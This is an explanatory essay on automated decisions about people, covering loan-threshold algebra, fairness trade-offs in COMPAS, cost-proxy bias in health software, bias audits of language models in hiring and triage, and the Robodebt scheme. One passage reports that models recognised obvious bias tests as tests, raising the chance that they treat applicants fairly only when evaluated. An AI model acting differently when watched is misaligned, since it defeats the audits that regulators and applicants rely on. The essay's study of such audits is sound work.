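# Safeguards for automated decisions that change people's lives, and how they apply to robots

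## How software comes to decide about people

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or effectively determines, even if a person signs it. Banks use such software to approve loans, employers to sort job applicants, insurers to screen requests for treatment, and prison authorities to estimate who will commit another crime. They adopt it to save time and money, and often in the hope of treating like cases alike. In decision support, the software produces an output that a person should weigh before deciding. In both cases, one organisation, the developer, usually builds the system, and another, the deployer, uses it to decide about people. For example, a credit-scoring company may develop a system that a bank deploys.

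### One loan application

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan of €900, on which the bank would earn €100 in interest. Her application form and credit file first become a row of data. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial from the makers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses German credit records of this kind. They cover 1,000 applicants and have 20 fields for each, including the state of the checking account, savings, employment, housing, age, number of dependants and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Each record also includes the outcome to be predicted, "good" or "bad" credit. Of the 1,000 applicants, 300 have bad credit, so the base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, is 30%.

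A model fitted to records like these turns the woman's row into a score, a number that estimates how likely an event is for one person. The bank compares her score with a threshold, the score at which the decision changes from approval to refusal. If her score is a 12% chance of default and the threshold is 10%, the bank refuses her.

*Transparent, Explainable, and Accountable AI for Robotics* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) points out that American credit law entitles an applicant who receives a refusal letter to the reasons for the refusal, even when a scoring system produced it. Such an explanation is an account of why this decision came out as it did. She may use it to ask for human review, a check by a person able to change the decision, or to contest the refusal in another way, through an internal appeal, a regulator or a court. A careful bank will already have considered cases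 like hers in an impact assessment, a written study, made before the system goes into use, of whom it could harm and how the bank will prevent that.

### Where the threshold comes from

The 10% follows from the bank's money. Let p be the probability that the applicant defaults, g the bank's gain if she repays and L its loss if she does not. On average, lending earns the bank

(1 − p) × g − p × L

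and refusing earns it nothing. Lending therefore loses money when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × g. Moving every p to one side gives p × (g + L) > g, so the bank refuses when

p > g / (g + L)

With g = 100 and L = 900, the threshold is 100/1,000, or 10%. On each loan at the woman's 12%, the bank expects to gain €88 and lose €108, a net loss of €20.

If her score is accurate, 88 of every 100 people with that score would have repaid, and the bank refuses all 100. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of the formula, which implies that the best decision can be to act as if the less likely outcome were the true one. The 88 are false positives, people wrongly flagged, and the bank will never learn which ones they were. A false negative is a person wrongly not flagged, here an approved applicant who defaults. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives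 and more false negatives.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) simulates lenders that lose 4 or 10 times as much on a default as they earn on a repaid loan, and the formula gives them thresholds of 20% and about 9%. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) works backwards from a real cutoff to the ratio. American lenders commonly required a FICO credit score of 620 for their better rates (scores run from 300 to 850, and higher is safer). In a sample of about 300,000 scores from 2003, that cutoff corresponded to a default rate of 18%. A lender that breaks even at that rate must lose 82/18, or about 4.6 times, as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one.

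But the 18% is the chance of falling at least 90 days behind on any account. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters to the lender, the chance of default on the new loan. Hardt and colleagues put that chance at about 2%. With 2% in the formula, the implied ratio is 49 to 1 for the same cutoff and applicants.

The formula also assumes that scores are accurate, so that 12 in 100 people who score 12% default. In the scikit-learn example, a bad loan costs five times as much as a missed good one, so the formula puts the threshold at 1/6, or about 17% (the tutorial itself gives 1/5). The developers instead searched for the threshold that cost least in repeated trials on the training records, and got 2%. On applicants held back for testing, this threshold cut the total cost from 232 units, at the software's default of 50%, to 134. When they searched on the same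 records that had trained the model, they got 28%, which they attributed to overfitting, meaning that the model had fitted accidents in its data. With a small data set, the threshold can therefore be much less reliable than the algebra suggests.

A model's risk scores also become inaccurate when the population changes. Elkan derives the correction for a new base rate, assuming that applicants who repay and those who default each look the same as before. If a model trained where 30% of borrowers default is moved to a town where 10% do, an applicant it scores at 20% has a true risk of about 6%. A bank that refuses anyone above 10% would turn her down unless it corrected her score.

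Both g and L are the bank's own gains and losses. What the refusal costs the woman appears nowhere in the formula.

### Rules, scores, learned models and language models

The simplest systems apply fixed rules that a person wrote, such as "refuse anyone under 18". Anyone who can read the rule can predict the result. Other systems calculate a statistical score. Analysts choose a handful of facts and estimate from past cases how much each should count, and the software adds up the weighted values for each new applicant.

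A machine-learned model leaves more of this work to the computer. The model in the scikit-learn example builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, so the effect of one field can depend on many others. Statistical models also fit numbers to past cases, so the boundary between the two is loose. The difference for the applicant is whether anyone can follow the calculation. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) contrasts a single decision tree for credit with more complex models. A bank can trace the tree step by step from income and credit history to the result, while outside methods can only approximate how a complex model reaches its result.

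Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read the application file itself. In the simplest design described in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026), one model receives the text of an application and a guidebook and returns the decision. This is fast, but there is no explicit check that the file is complete, and the model can miss a violation when the decisive fact must be inferred from several others. An agent is a language model that can also take steps of its own. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by such systems, includes a set-up in which the model may request one more record, such as a reference check, before it approves or refuses a loan. The model has to give a verdict and an interest tier but not a probability of default, so there is no threshold for a bank to set or an outsider to inspect. Its decisions still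 strike a balance between wrongly refusing and wrongly approving applicants, but perhaps nobody chose that balance.

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that gives a language model a narrower job, checking loan files against the bank's lending policy. The model first turned the policy's 90 paragraphs into 36 usable rules, which experts can inspect and correct. It then compared each rule with each of 11 real applications, making 396 checks. The bank already knew of 13 policy exceptions in the files, and the prototype flagged 11. It missed one because the file also listed conditions from an older loan, and the model could not match the conditions to the right loan. It also found some problems that human reviewers had overlooked. The number of false alarms is unknown because Voboril and an expert examined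 only selected findings. The borrowers were companies, and the bank's staff still had to review what the prototype flagged.

### When support becomes decision

Voboril calls the checker decision support, and the description fits, though it fits less well elsewhere. Readers can't tell from the signature on a decision whether the signer weighed the software's output or merely passed it on. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a reviewer with hundreds of files has little time to resist it. Software can also settle a case before any person sees it, for instance by screening out an applicant.

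A pilot in Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, shows how hard it is to separate a person's decision from the software's. On 1 January 2026 the agency that runs Medicare launched WISeR, which requires doctors in six states to seek advance approval for certain procedures. According to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, contractors use AI to review the requests and issue initial decisions, and a licensed clinician must sign off before any denial. Whether the clinician reconsiders the case or just confirms the initial decision depends on time, information and incentives. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the contractors earn a percentage of the savings, though the agency says it monitors denials and can cut the payments. The digital-rights group EFF sued for records of the programme and says they show widespread delays and denials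 of care. EFF campaigns against the scheme and the records include complaints from providers, so they are better evidence that problems occurred than of how often the AI caused them.

British employers seem to have misjudged their own hiring systems. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from over 30 employers that used automated tools for tasks such as filtering CVs and running online behavioural assessments. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, many believed that they had a human "in the loop". But the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many were likely making solely automated decisions, which in European and UK law means decisions without meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding is not a reliable guide to how common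 this is among all employers. It does show that an organisation's own description of a system it uses is weak evidence of how the system works.

Louisiana went further by writing a risk score into law. Its prison department and Louisiana State University had developed the score, called TIGER, to work out which classes or counselling a prisoner needed. From 2018 the parole board also considered it among other factors. Under a 2024 law, a moderate or high score by itself bars a prisoner from a parole hearing, as ProPublica and the newsroom Verite News reported in April 2025. The score depends mostly on the prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, and nothing he does in prison to reform himself affects it.

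The reporters compared two men with the same score and similar records. Alonzo Allen went before the board in 2021, where a member asked whether the scoring tool might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70, had a hearing set for September 2024, but two months before it a letter told him he was no longer eligible. The score informed the board's decision about Allen but decided Alexander's case by itself, only because the rule for using it had changed. ProPublica and Verite News later found that the board had freed 185 prisoners in the governor's two years in office, compared with 858 in the two years before. The score is only part of the reason, since the same law also required unanimous votes and longer clean disciplinary records, and the governor had appointed most of the board.

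### From credit law to robots

Lawmakers first dealt with automated scoring in credit. In the 1970s the United States passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to make the credit industry more open. These laws affected scoring systems only indirectly, by requiring lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. European law addressed automated decisions directly. France's 1978 data law included a provision on them, and the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU replaced the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018. The GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects.

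Wachter and colleagues wrote just before the GDPR took effect, when American policy was leaning towards ethical design and self-regulation and European policy towards enforceable rights. They argue that it is dangerous to regulate decision software and robots separately, because concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability have the same origin in both and "must be addressed together", whatever the mix of hardware, software and data. For example, a security robot and predictive policing software both use automated processing to identify threats to public safety, so people have the same reason to want to understand either one.

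## Errors and unequal treatment inside the score

In the loan example, of every 100 applicants with the woman's score, the bank turned away 88 who were reliable borrowers, even though the score was accurate. Real scores are often inaccurate. The records behind a score can be wrong, the developer can choose a bad proxy, and the event it predicts can be so rare that most of the people flagged are flagged wrongly. When that event is more common in one group than in another, a score whose flags are equally reliable in both will still make certain errors more often in one of them.

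### Wrong records

An error in a person's file does the most harm when their score is near the threshold. The woman's score of 12% is just above the bank's limit of 10%. Suppose her credit file includes a missed payment by someone else with the same name, and that she would score 9% without it. The bank then refuses a customer it would have accepted, even though the model works as designed. Testing the model on thousands of applicants won't reveal the mistake, because one bad file barely changes the average. The woman would recognise it at once, but only if she saw the file.

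Mistakes in the records of past outcomes do wider damage, because developers use those records both to build a model and to test it. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested language models on emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. With simple instructions, a model chose the official urgency level in 79% of the practice cases in a triage handbook, but in only 57% of records from an American hospital. A nurse assigned the official level in those records when the patient arrived, so some of the model's apparent errors may be the nurse's. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same method got 52% right on Korean hospital records, where experts had checked the levels afterwards. Hospital records also contain less detail than handbook cases.

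Crime records also leave out many crimes. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. A score for reoffending therefore depends on whom the police catch. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The records then show reoffending rates of 40% and 30%. A model fitted to these records rates the group caught more often as riskier, and the score looks accurate when tested against the same records.

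### Cost in place of illness

Accurate records also mislead when they measure the wrong thing. Many American health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because the software predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how sick the patient was.

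Developers usually keep such software secret, so outsiders can document a gap but usually can't find its cause. Here the researchers had the inputs, the scores and the later health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used each patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict spending in the next. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

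At the cutoff for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Yet the two groups had similar costs at the same score. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients' care $4,995. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less, so an accurate forecast of spending would understate how ill Black patients were. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and the demands of work or child care, and to distrust and discrimination within the health system.

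The researchers simulated a correction to see how this affected selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the top 3% rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could reproduce that result exactly, because the simulation used illnesses patients turned out to have, which working software has to predict. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's own data, identical except for what each one predicted, and compared the top 3% under each.

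| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those ranked highest-risk. The new model was better at finding sick patients, which was the programme's purpose, although it was worse at finding expensive ones.

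The doctors who considered the software's suggestions corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference. Choosing the patients predicted to be sickest at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias, so the problem wasn't limited to one hospital. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. A trial version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. The developers changed only the quantity the model predicted and did not need to add race to the model or find a new learning method.

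### Rare events

A score can be wrong about most of the people it flags even when the records are correct and the target is right. Suppose a benefits agency runs fraud-detection software on 100,000 claimants, of whom 1% are committing fraud. The software catches 90% of the people committing fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants.

- Of the 1,000 people committing fraud, the software flags 900.
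- Of the 99,000 honest people, it flags 4,950.

The agency now has 5,850 flags, of which 900, or 15%, are correct. The other 85% are for honest people. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the software as 95% accurate, since it classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 claimants correctly, but software that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate.

Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the fraudulent ones. Even if the software caught every fraudulent claimant, the share of correct flags would rise only to 17%. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

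The same software's flags are right much more often where fraud is common. If 10% of claimants were committing fraud, it would flag 9,000 fraudulent claimants and 4,500 honest ones, so two-thirds of the flags would be right. A trial on files that investigators already suspect can therefore greatly overstate how often the flags will be right when the software is used on all claimants.

A second check can help if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If such a test had the same error rates and examined the 5,850 flagged people, it would flag 810 frauds and about 250 honest people again, and 77% of the remaining flags would be right. But a test that reads the same faulty records will tend to repeat the same mistakes. The harm also depends on what the agency does with a flag. Asking the 4,950 honest people for another payslip would be a modest inconvenience to them, but stopping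 their payments could leave them unable to pay the rent.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, developed by the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Some American courts use it, and in 2016 Wisconsin's highest court ruled in Loomis that judges may consider it at sentencing. The same year, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* compared the 2013 and 2014 scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It counted scores above 4 as high risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black people were about half as likely as White people to have a low-risk score.

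Northpointe answered with a different measure, predictive parity. Among defendants whom COMPAS labelled high risk, about the same share of Black and White people went on to reoffend. Flores and two other researchers defended the score on the related ground of calibration, meaning that a given score, say 7, implies the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova checked 6,150 of the Broward County defendants and confirmed both sides' descriptions of the data. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had predictive parity at ProPublica's cutoff, but its error rates were very unequal between the two groups.

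She traced the conflict to the base rates. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. For any group and any threshold,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend;
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend;
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score does not flag;
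- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score flags.

To derive the identity, consider a group of N people. Of these, pN reoffend, and the score flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. In the fraud example, the identity gives a false positive rate of 1/99 × 4,950/900 × 0.9 = 5%.

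Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a score has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are right (PPV) | 70% | 70% |
| Share of reoffenders missed (FNR) | 30% | 30% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged (FPR) | 30% | 13% |
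| Share of everyone flagged | 50% | 30% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but among people who will never reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. This can happen even if the model doesn't use race and nobody intended any harm.

The identity shows that some gap in error rates was unavoidable for COMPAS, but the base rates may be wrong, since they come from the same incomplete crime records. Differences in age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge also don't explain the whole gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for those differences.

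### Which fairness measures can hold together

When base rates differ between groups, a score with predictive parity can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates unless every flag is correct. That leaves three options, and the two groups in the table illustrate the drawbacks of each.

A developer can keep the PPV at 70% and accept unequal false positive rates, as in the table. Lowering group A's false positive rate to group B's 13% at the same PPV would mean missing 70% of group A's reoffenders instead of 30%. Using the real COMPAS data, Chouldechova finds that the score would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. The developer can also give up predictive parity and set the false positive rate at 20% and the false negative rate at 30% in both groups. A flag would then be right 78% of the time in group A and 60% in group B.

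Chouldechova thinks giving up predictive parity may be the best choice in some cases, and notes that a court could do it by setting a different threshold for each group. But two defendants with the same score could then get different treatment because of their race.

Some other combinations are easier to satisfy. Calibration and predictive parity often occur together, though a score can have one without the other if the two groups' scores are spread differently above the threshold. A score can also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, which Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds. Statistical parity, which requires the score to flag the same share of each group, conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ, unless the score is no better than chance.

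American employment regulators use a loose version of statistical parity. Under this version, the acceptance rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group (Kusner and Loftus, 2020, *The long road to fairer algorithms*). If the flags in the table meant rejecting job applicants, an employer would accept 50% of group A and 70% of group B. The ratio is 71%, so the employer would fail the 80% rule even though the score has perfect predictive parity.

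The most important measure depends on what happens to the people the software flags. When a flag brings a penalty, false positives cause the harm. If a flag added 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would never have reoffended would serve about two months more on average than their counterparts in group B. When a flag brings help, as in the health-care programme, the people the software misses lose out. A score used to help people can also later be used to penalise them, as happened with Louisiana's TIGER, and a fairness test from the earlier use is then not enough.

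For this reason a law shouldn't impose a single measure on every automated decision. But leaving the choice of measure open also causes problems. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) complain in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that the Act's warnings against discriminatory effects don't come with any measure of fairness, and they propose a public dashboard showing several. Such measures are easy to get wrong, as their own paper does when it defines equalized odds as equal true positive rates and equal false negative rates. Those two rates always add up to 100%, so the definition ignores false positives, and the score in the table satisfies it.

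A more useful rule would make each deployer publish the base rate, both error rates and the share of flags that prove right for every group. The deployer would also have to say which of these it chose to equalise and why, so that people could argue about the choice. They would also need to know what counts as a correct prediction. For example, the health-care software was well calibrated for cost but not for illness, and COMPAS was calibrated for the offences that police had recorded.

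These problems are reasons to examine scores closely, but they don't show that people judge better without them. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical tools were more accurate than professionals, as well as studies of racial bias in the professionals' own decisions.

### Language models that screen applicants and patients

The health-care and COMPAS data are more than ten years old, and neither tool was a language model. To test language models that read applications directly, researchers use a method from field studies of human employers. They submit applications that are identical except for the name, which suggests a race or sex, and compare the answers.

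Newer models have given different results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications each for real entry-level jobs in the United States, and asked whether to offer a phone interview, "yes" or "no". GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. A large field experiment with human employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

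Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected in the later stages of training and have since moved closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one model in their study dates from before 2024. An employer who checked only for bias against Black applicants would have missed most of the gaps they found.

An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the form of the question could also reverse the result in hiring, lending and emergency triage. Across 40,726 requests, five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applicants, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of 36 planned comparisons between racial groups or between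 the sexes showed a statistically reliable difference.

This is reassuring only to the extent that the test could detect small biases. The data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study for hiring, but could not rule one out for lending or triage. The study also used only 12 basic profiles in each field. When Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial biases to the triage rankings, their method reliably detected the larger ones but not those as small as the effects in dispute.

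When asked what an undisguised comparison was for, the models described it as a test of bias or fairness in 89% of their open-ended answers. The figure was 2% when the applications varied in quality, which hid the comparison. A model that gives equal treatment in an obvious test may not do so in ordinary use, so the ranking results rely on the disguised version. This possible difference matters for any regulator that requires bias audits of hiring tools, as New York City does.

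*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias by name, including Indian surnames associated with particular castes. The order of the applications affected the rankings at least as much as any demographic difference did. The first candidate on a list gained 0.11 places out of four, and order also changed the outcome when models compared applicants in pairs. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically or by date of application, the same people will gain the advantage every time. The employer can prevent this by scoring applicants one at a time or by shuffling the list and ranking it again. In the tests, numerical scores generally distinguished stronger from weaker qualifications better than a simple pass or fail.

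Tests using patient cases are less reassuring, though most of the evidence concerns older models. Lee and colleagues varied the stated sex and race of 205 emergency patients, but not the medical details, and gave the resulting 2,280 versions to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. The urgency ratings differed by sex, and by more in some racial groups than in others, so separate checks for sex and race could miss part of the problem. The researchers assumed that neither should affect triage, but acknowledge that sex can sometimes be medically relevant. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese models, found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. One model, Qwen, gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication and recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients.

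These studies disagree partly because they used different models, questions and cases. Kusner and Loftus warn that experiments like these can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of a person's background are as easy to change as a name. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed a test that changed only patients' names. It never used race, so two patients with identical insurance claims got identical scores. The bias came from the claims, which differed between equally sick patients.

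## How one faulty rule harms thousands of people

A caseworker who misreads a benefit rule gets only her own files wrong, but if a developer writes the same misreading into software, every office that uses the software repeats it. Colleagues might decide similar cases differently from the caseworker, and somebody might notice the discrepancy. The software's error is harder to notice because it produces the same wrong result everywhere, which looks like consistency.

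Changing one software setting can have the effect of a new law. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to recommend whether to detain a person. The agency reconfigured the tool so that it could no longer recommend release, without going through the formal process for making rules. One study estimated that this change cut releases by half.

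Agencies often buy such software to save staff time, so fewer people look at each case. The person affected then has to show that the result is wrong, and the agency sees each complaint as a problem with one case. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2020, had all these weaknesses.

### A year's income divided by 26

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they have no wages. The tax office holds only the total that an employer reports for a period, and the employer can give that period as the whole financial year. According to the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), software compared the tax office's total with the income the person had declared. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, the software spread the total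 evenly over every fortnight in the period.

Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, loses his job, and spends the other 13 on benefit with no wages. He declares everything correctly, but his employer reports the pay as covering the whole year. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 a fortnight. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

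| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | not claimed | A$100 |
| False overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt is A$5,850, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises it to A$6,435. Averaging assigns half his wages to months when he earned nothing. It also understates his income in the months he worked, but that doesn't help him because he claimed nothing then.

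If the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the software would have placed all the wages in the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. Averaging would also have given the right result if he had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Averaging therefore works for people with steady wages, but many people on benefits move in and out of work. The judge who approved the first settlement said this should have been "obvious" to the government, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021).

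The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out manually, and just over 95% differed. That figure counts differences of any size, so some of those people may still have owed money. But it was a strong reason not to bill anyone based on an average alone.

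### The reversed burden of proof

Whoever claims a debt ordinarily has to prove it. Before Robodebt, the department reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where overpayment looked most likely. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the difference remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Staff seldom used averages, and usually only when the person agreed the average was right.

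Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. The department planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and the promised savings depended on its officers not handling most of them. It sent people letters showing the employer's total and told them to go online and explain it. If they did not, the software treated the average as proof of a debt.

Many people had little chance of disproving a debt. The wages could be five years old, while the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. Letters went to old addresses, and officials deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number to push people online. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, the number of files it had once reviewed in a year. At the pilot's rate, about 12,000 a week would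 go unanswered. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

Replying didn't always help. Some people correctly confirmed the employer's total for the year, and the software then averaged it and billed them.

The reversed burden also made the scheme's results look better than they were. The department said that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. But the 80% included people who owed nothing and had lost their payslips, so neither number measured how often the department was wrong.

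Three safeguards were missing between the letter and the bill. No officer had to obtain the employer's pay records before the department claimed a debt. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. People could face debt collectors, or lose their tax refunds, before anyone had established that they owed money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended plain-language explanations, a clear route to review, and a general rule against collecting a debt while the person disputes it.

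The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* points out that the US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 forbids agencies to cut off benefits because of a computer match unless they first verify it and let the person respond. Robodebt let people respond but left out the verification.

### Warnings that stopped nothing

Lawyers, staff and a tribunal all warned the government that something was wrong. A summary of the Royal Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes what officials did with the warnings. The last column below draws mainly on the Commission's recommendations.

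| Year | Warning | What officials did | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with benefits law | Removed any mention of averaging from the proposal to Cabinet | Legal advice attached to every such proposal |
| 2015 | 60% of people in the pilot did not respond | Kept the written briefing from going to the head of the department | A proper evaluation before launch |
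| 2016–17 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, reported that the process missed information needed to calculate debts | Failed to engage with her concerns, even after she wrote to the head of the department | A working channel for staff to report faults |
| 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it was insufficient evidence of a debt | Did not appeal, and kept averaging | Published rulings, and a system for acting on important ones |
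| 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the legal basis | Withheld the 2014 advice, then gave a false account of how they had dealt with it | A legal duty to assist the investigation, and an independent auditor of automated decisions |
| 2018 | An outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Never had the draft finalised | A three-month deadline to finalise advice or record why not |

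The tribunal could correct only one person's debt at a time. When it ruled against averaging, the department obtained other evidence for that person and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings, so other people with the same problem were unlikely to hear of them. In 2019, after a recipient named Masterton sued, the department recalculated her debt in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

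The Ombudsman's investigation may even have prolonged the scheme. An outside check depends on the documents it can obtain, and officials misled the Ombudsman. He reported in April 2017 that the system produced accurate debts from the information available. Ministers and departments then cited his report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

A second court case, brought by Deanna Amato, finally forced a change. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that an average could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady. The responsible minister did not learn of this advice until five weeks later. In November the government settled the case, and the Federal Court declared that a decision-maker could not conclude from averaged tax data that a debt existed. The government stopped relying on averages alone that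 month and closed the scheme in June 2020.

### Refunds, settlements and findings

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Some of these people had received too much benefit, but the government could not prove this from an average. The class action covered a larger group of about 648,000 people, including some who had never paid their debts and others whose debts were based on income details they had supplied themselves.

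The first settlement, approved in June 2021, provided A$112 million including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The judge called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration", but he suspected a mistake rather than a conspiracy and was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful.

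The Royal Commission, which obtained more than 958,000 government documents, reached a harsher conclusion in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of legal foundation. It heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

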